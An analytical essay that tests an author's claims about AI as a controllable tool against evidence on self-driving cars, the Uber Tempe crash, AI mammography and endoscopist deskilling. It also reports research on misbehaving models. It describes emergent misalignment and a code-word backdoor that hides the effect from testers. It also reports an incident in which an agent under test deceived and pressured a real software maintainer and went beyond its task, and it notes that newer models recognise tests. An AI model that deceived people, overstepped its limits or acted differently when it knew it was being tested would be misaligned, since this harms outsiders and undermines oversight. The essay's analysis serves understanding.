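The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2, where Julia places Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. At level 4, the car does all the driving and can stop safely without a person's help, but only under set conditions, such as within one city or in good weather. A level 5 car can drive itself wherever and whenever an ordinary human driver could.

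By the end of 2025, level 4 cars were carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Chinese company Baidu was selling them in Wuhan and other cities. These services don't refute Julia's claim about level 5, because each company limits where its cars go.

The safety record so far favours Julia's prediction in the book. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The distance is too short to show much about deaths. American driving causes about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average fewer than one fatal crash over 56.7 million miles.

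Julia gave three reasons for his "never". Forecasts presented at the CES trade show kept slipping, from five years away in 2018 to 15 years in 2019 and then to 2050. Traffic at the Place de l'Étoile in Paris follows no highway code. And a Waymo car kept stopping, seemingly for no reason, because a passer-by had a stop sign sticking out of a bag. The first reason shows only that the forecasters were too optimistic. The second relies on too high a standard, since a level 5 car needs to cope with the Étoile only as well as a human driver does.

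The stop sign is a better argument, because streets produce endless odd situations and a level 5 car would have to handle all of them. Even level 4 cars sometimes fail to cope. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions because their requests for remote staff to confirm what to do had piled up. This is good evidence that level 5 is difficult. But past mistakes don't show that no future system could handle unfamiliar situations as well as people do, which Julia would need to show to support his claim that level 5 will never happen.

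Julia and Khayat do give a general reason, that a car lacks the intelligence "to react to situations that have not been programmed". The level 4 services count against this. Nobody could list in advance everything that happens on the streets of San Francisco in a week, so a car that reacted only to listed situations would fail there within a day. The cars can drive there because training lets them respond sensibly to many situations that nobody described to them.

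The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, tests Julia's view of responsibility. Julia and Khayat say that the car hit a cyclist because its software treated a cyclist as too improbable at that place and time, while the supervising driver was sending text messages. In November 2019, after the book came out, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Herzberg was on foot, pushing a bicycle across the road, and that the driver was watching a television programme on her phone.

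The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and could have stopped in roughly a third of that distance. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing the classification. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which is close to what Julia says about probability. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to stop the car from braking at false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed.

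This fits the causal reading of the design claim, since a series of engineering decisions led to the crash. It also supports Julia's view that designers should answer for failures, because a careful team would have expected people to cross the road in the wrong place. The board, however, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

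The crash also shows that giving a person control of a machine doesn't ensure that they supervise it. A person sat behind the wheel with a working brake pedal and the job of using it. By Julia's definition the car was therefore a tool under human supervision, but nobody was supervising it in the last few seconds before the crash. The board found that Uber had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

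### The Senate hearing of 2025

Julia's accuracy became a public issue in France after he spoke to the Senate's economic affairs committee on 18 June 2025. The Senate's notice for the hearing described him as the designer of Siri and a specialist in artificial intelligence. That summer the philosopher Thibaut Giraud, who runs the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, published a long video attacking what Julia had told the senators about generative AI. The dispute spread to Julia's CV, because Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber founded the company that launched Siri, and Apple had bought it before Julia arrived. The newspaper *Libération* checked the accusations in August and found them partly exaggerated.

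## What recent trials, experiments and incidents show

The dispute over the Senate hearing was about how accurately Julia describes AI. His thesis could be right even if many of his examples are wrong, so it is worth testing against better evidence. Researchers produced a good deal of such evidence in 2025 and 2026, although they were not writing about Julia.

### Mammograms and the second reader

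In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with AI-supported screening. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods, so a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the screening method.

In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to the trial's 2023 interim report by Kristina Lång and colleagues. About a tenth of examinations should get the top score, so the average should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The interim report's figure was 44%.

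Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that false alarms were equally rare in both groups. The percentages are shares of all the cancers that doctors found at screening or before the next round. Doctors found 338 at screening and 82 later with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it.

The rate of cancers appearing between screenings was 12% lower per woman screened, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce one of that size. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused any trouble. It will take longer to find out how many lives the extra detection saves, if any.

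Even so, this is close to the best evidence Julia could have for augmentation. A statistical tool increased what radiologists could do, and they still decided which women to call back for more tests. The software did make one important decision, whether a second radiologist would look at the images. But people chose the threshold for that decision and can change it, so this fits the looser reading of Julia's definition.

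The trial doesn't show that the remaining radiologist is necessary, because no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone. Julia would need that comparison to argue that a person with AI does better than AI by itself.

### Doctors without their software

In July 2025, Julia warned in the French newspaper *La Tribune* that AI can make people stupid. The following month, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of a more specific worry, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

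During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. Researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

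Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News*, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that a drop of this size, which they saw in several centres and among most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior". This kind of study cannot establish that, because the researchers looked back at existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. Something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop.

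Two other figures from the study suggest that something else did change. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before they started using it. Lost skill could explain this only if, within three months, it had lowered the doctors' detection rate by more than the software raised it. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would lower the rate both with and without the software.

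If the effect is real, it supports Julia's warning but is also a problem for him. The doctor is there partly to catch what the software misses, and a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas will catch less. People can then lose some control over a tool simply by using it. Julia's usual remedy, teaching people to think critically, would not help much with this. Regular practice without the software, which some experts have recommended, seems more promising.

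### An experiment with insecure code

Julia says that machines work from data people choose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues chose the data and got a result they had not expected.

Researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what to do about boredom. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some answers recommended that AI enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

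The eight questions make the effect look bigger than it usually was. On a broader set of questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50% for some newer models.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not arise in the control conditions, where the training code was either secure or insecure for an educational purpose. In the educational condition, the assistant supplied the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. So the change in the model's other answers depended on the assistant giving bad code to someone who had not asked for it, not just on the flaws themselves.

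In another variation, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a code word. The resulting model gave harmful answers to general questions when the word was present, but almost never without it. Someone who tested the model without knowing the word would probably have concluded it was safe.

This result doesn't contradict the causal reading of the design claim, because people picked every example and ran the training. But they did not intend the model to become hostile, and the researchers wrote that they had discovered the effect by accident. Facebook's negotiating bots also learned to bluff without anyone asking them to, but bluffing helped them get better deals, whereas hostile remarks about humanity don't help anyone write insecure code.

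This research supports the correction reading fairly well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its earlier behavior. Julia could take this as support for his view that makers can change what their systems do. But someone has to notice the problem first, and an ordinary test could easily miss one triggered by a code word.

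### A test that reached the real internet

The insecure-code models only produced text, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an AI agent act against people unconnected to its task.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, in which agents had tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, an agent took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times.

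In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

No person had specified these actions, so the agent acted autonomously. AISI wrote that the agent "was never instructed to deceive" and that the deception arose as it pursued its task. This contradicts Julia's statement that AI tools do not function autonomously, unless he means only that they do not choose their final task, which is true of Mythos 5 here.

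Julia could reply, with good reason, that people made nearly every decision that led to the incident. AISI's staff set the task, gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs they also misconfigured the instructions, so the task seemed impossible by permitted means. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that nobody was monitoring the tests, a failure this incident shared with several similar ones at AI companies.

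The reply supports the causal reading, and with it Julia's view that people should answer for what their machines do. The foresight reading still fails, because AISI had used such arrangements before and wrote that it had not anticipated behavior this extensive and severe. The missing filters and bad instructions also didn't cause all of the behavior, since the agent sometimes went outside the exercise even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

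AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. During those three days AISI could have stopped the machine but did not know it needed to, which is the situation Wiener had worried about. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI then studied whether the agent had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the summary of past work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When questioned separately, the model usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and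 was outside its task, but it went ahead every time they let it continue the task. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 attempts.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Julia could fairly cite this drop as an apparent correction, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise tests of their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising tests. The researchers also warned that their results came from cybersecurity exercises and might not apply elsewhere.

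None of this outright refutes the description of AI as a tool under human control. The incident happened during a test, with models in a configuration not sold to the public, and people stopped it. But they had not foreseen it, and Anthropic had already trained the model to avoid harm.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Julia holds that machines invent nothing and that the person who writes the prompt is the creator. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Their proof is an unusually good test of both claims.

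The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which are exactly divisible only by 1 and themselves. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*. The hypothesis implies that, once *x* is larger than a few thousand, the error is always less than √*x* × ln *x* / 8π, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million. The true count is 37,607,912,018, and the formula is off by only 38,263. Checking individual cases can never prove the hypothesis because there are infinitely many of them.

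Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

Alpöge says that he thought of combining two techniques that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided the search towards a setting where they might work for the full problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that amazed him, including a crucial one about how long a chain of mathematical operations should be. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he is not a neutral witness to how much Claude contributed, and checking a proof in Lean does not show who thought of it.

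If his account is roughly right, Claude invented something, because the proof did not exist before and so could not have been in its training data. The proof draws on earlier methods, as do most proofs that mathematicians write, so Julia's objection that Claude only recombined existing mathematics could be made about their work too. As with AlphaGo, Julia's case is stronger if inventing means choosing the task, since Riemann posed the problem and Alpöge decided to work on it.

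Joint authorship describes this proof better than the claim that the prompt's author is the creator. Alpöge did far more than type a request, and the proof might not exist without him. But he did not have the crucial suggestion in mind when he asked for help, and he credits Claude with it. Joint authorship is also compatible with augmentation, since Alpöge used the system to do something he had wanted to do since he was a student.

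*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including building better AI. A proof by itself is not evidence that Claude would resist control, but it does undermine one reason for dismissing such warnings, the belief that machines can only repeat what people already know.

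Lean also gave people unusual control over the result. They could trust the proof without trusting Claude or understanding the argument, because a separate program checked each step. Few other uses of AI can be checked this strictly. For example, no program can confirm in the same way that a loan decision was fair or that an agent left strangers alone.

### Control as work for institutions

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a position close to Julia's without relying on the design claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it a tool that people can and should keep under control. They explicitly present "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Julia tends not to separate the description from the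 recommendation.

They do not assume that developers understand their systems or can train them to behave well in every situation. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, for instance, the model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. So they want many defences outside the model, such as email filters, limits on what a system may access, monitoring, audits and mechanisms that shut a system down when something goes wrong. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

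The AISI incident fits this view well. A maintainer who reviewed the code stopped the attempt, which Mythos 5's training had not prevented. The measures AISI announced afterwards, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during tests, are the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Their optimism depends largely on the argument that AI spreads slowly through the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations must change how they work, they say, and will not hand important tasks to a system that hasn't proved reliable. Among driverless car companies, Waymo expanded gradually, while Cruise, which had a worse safety record, went out of business. The argument is reasonable for products but applies less well to AI agents that laboratories use internally. AISI warned after the incident that such agents could do harm in research settings before anyone releases them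 to the public.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in a September 2025 guide to their essay that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint article with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon escapes human control. The two groups still disagreed about how quickly AI would advance, but they agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, and that AI should not be making important decisions or running critical systems. Julia and Khayat wrote much the same in 2019 when defining what AI already was.
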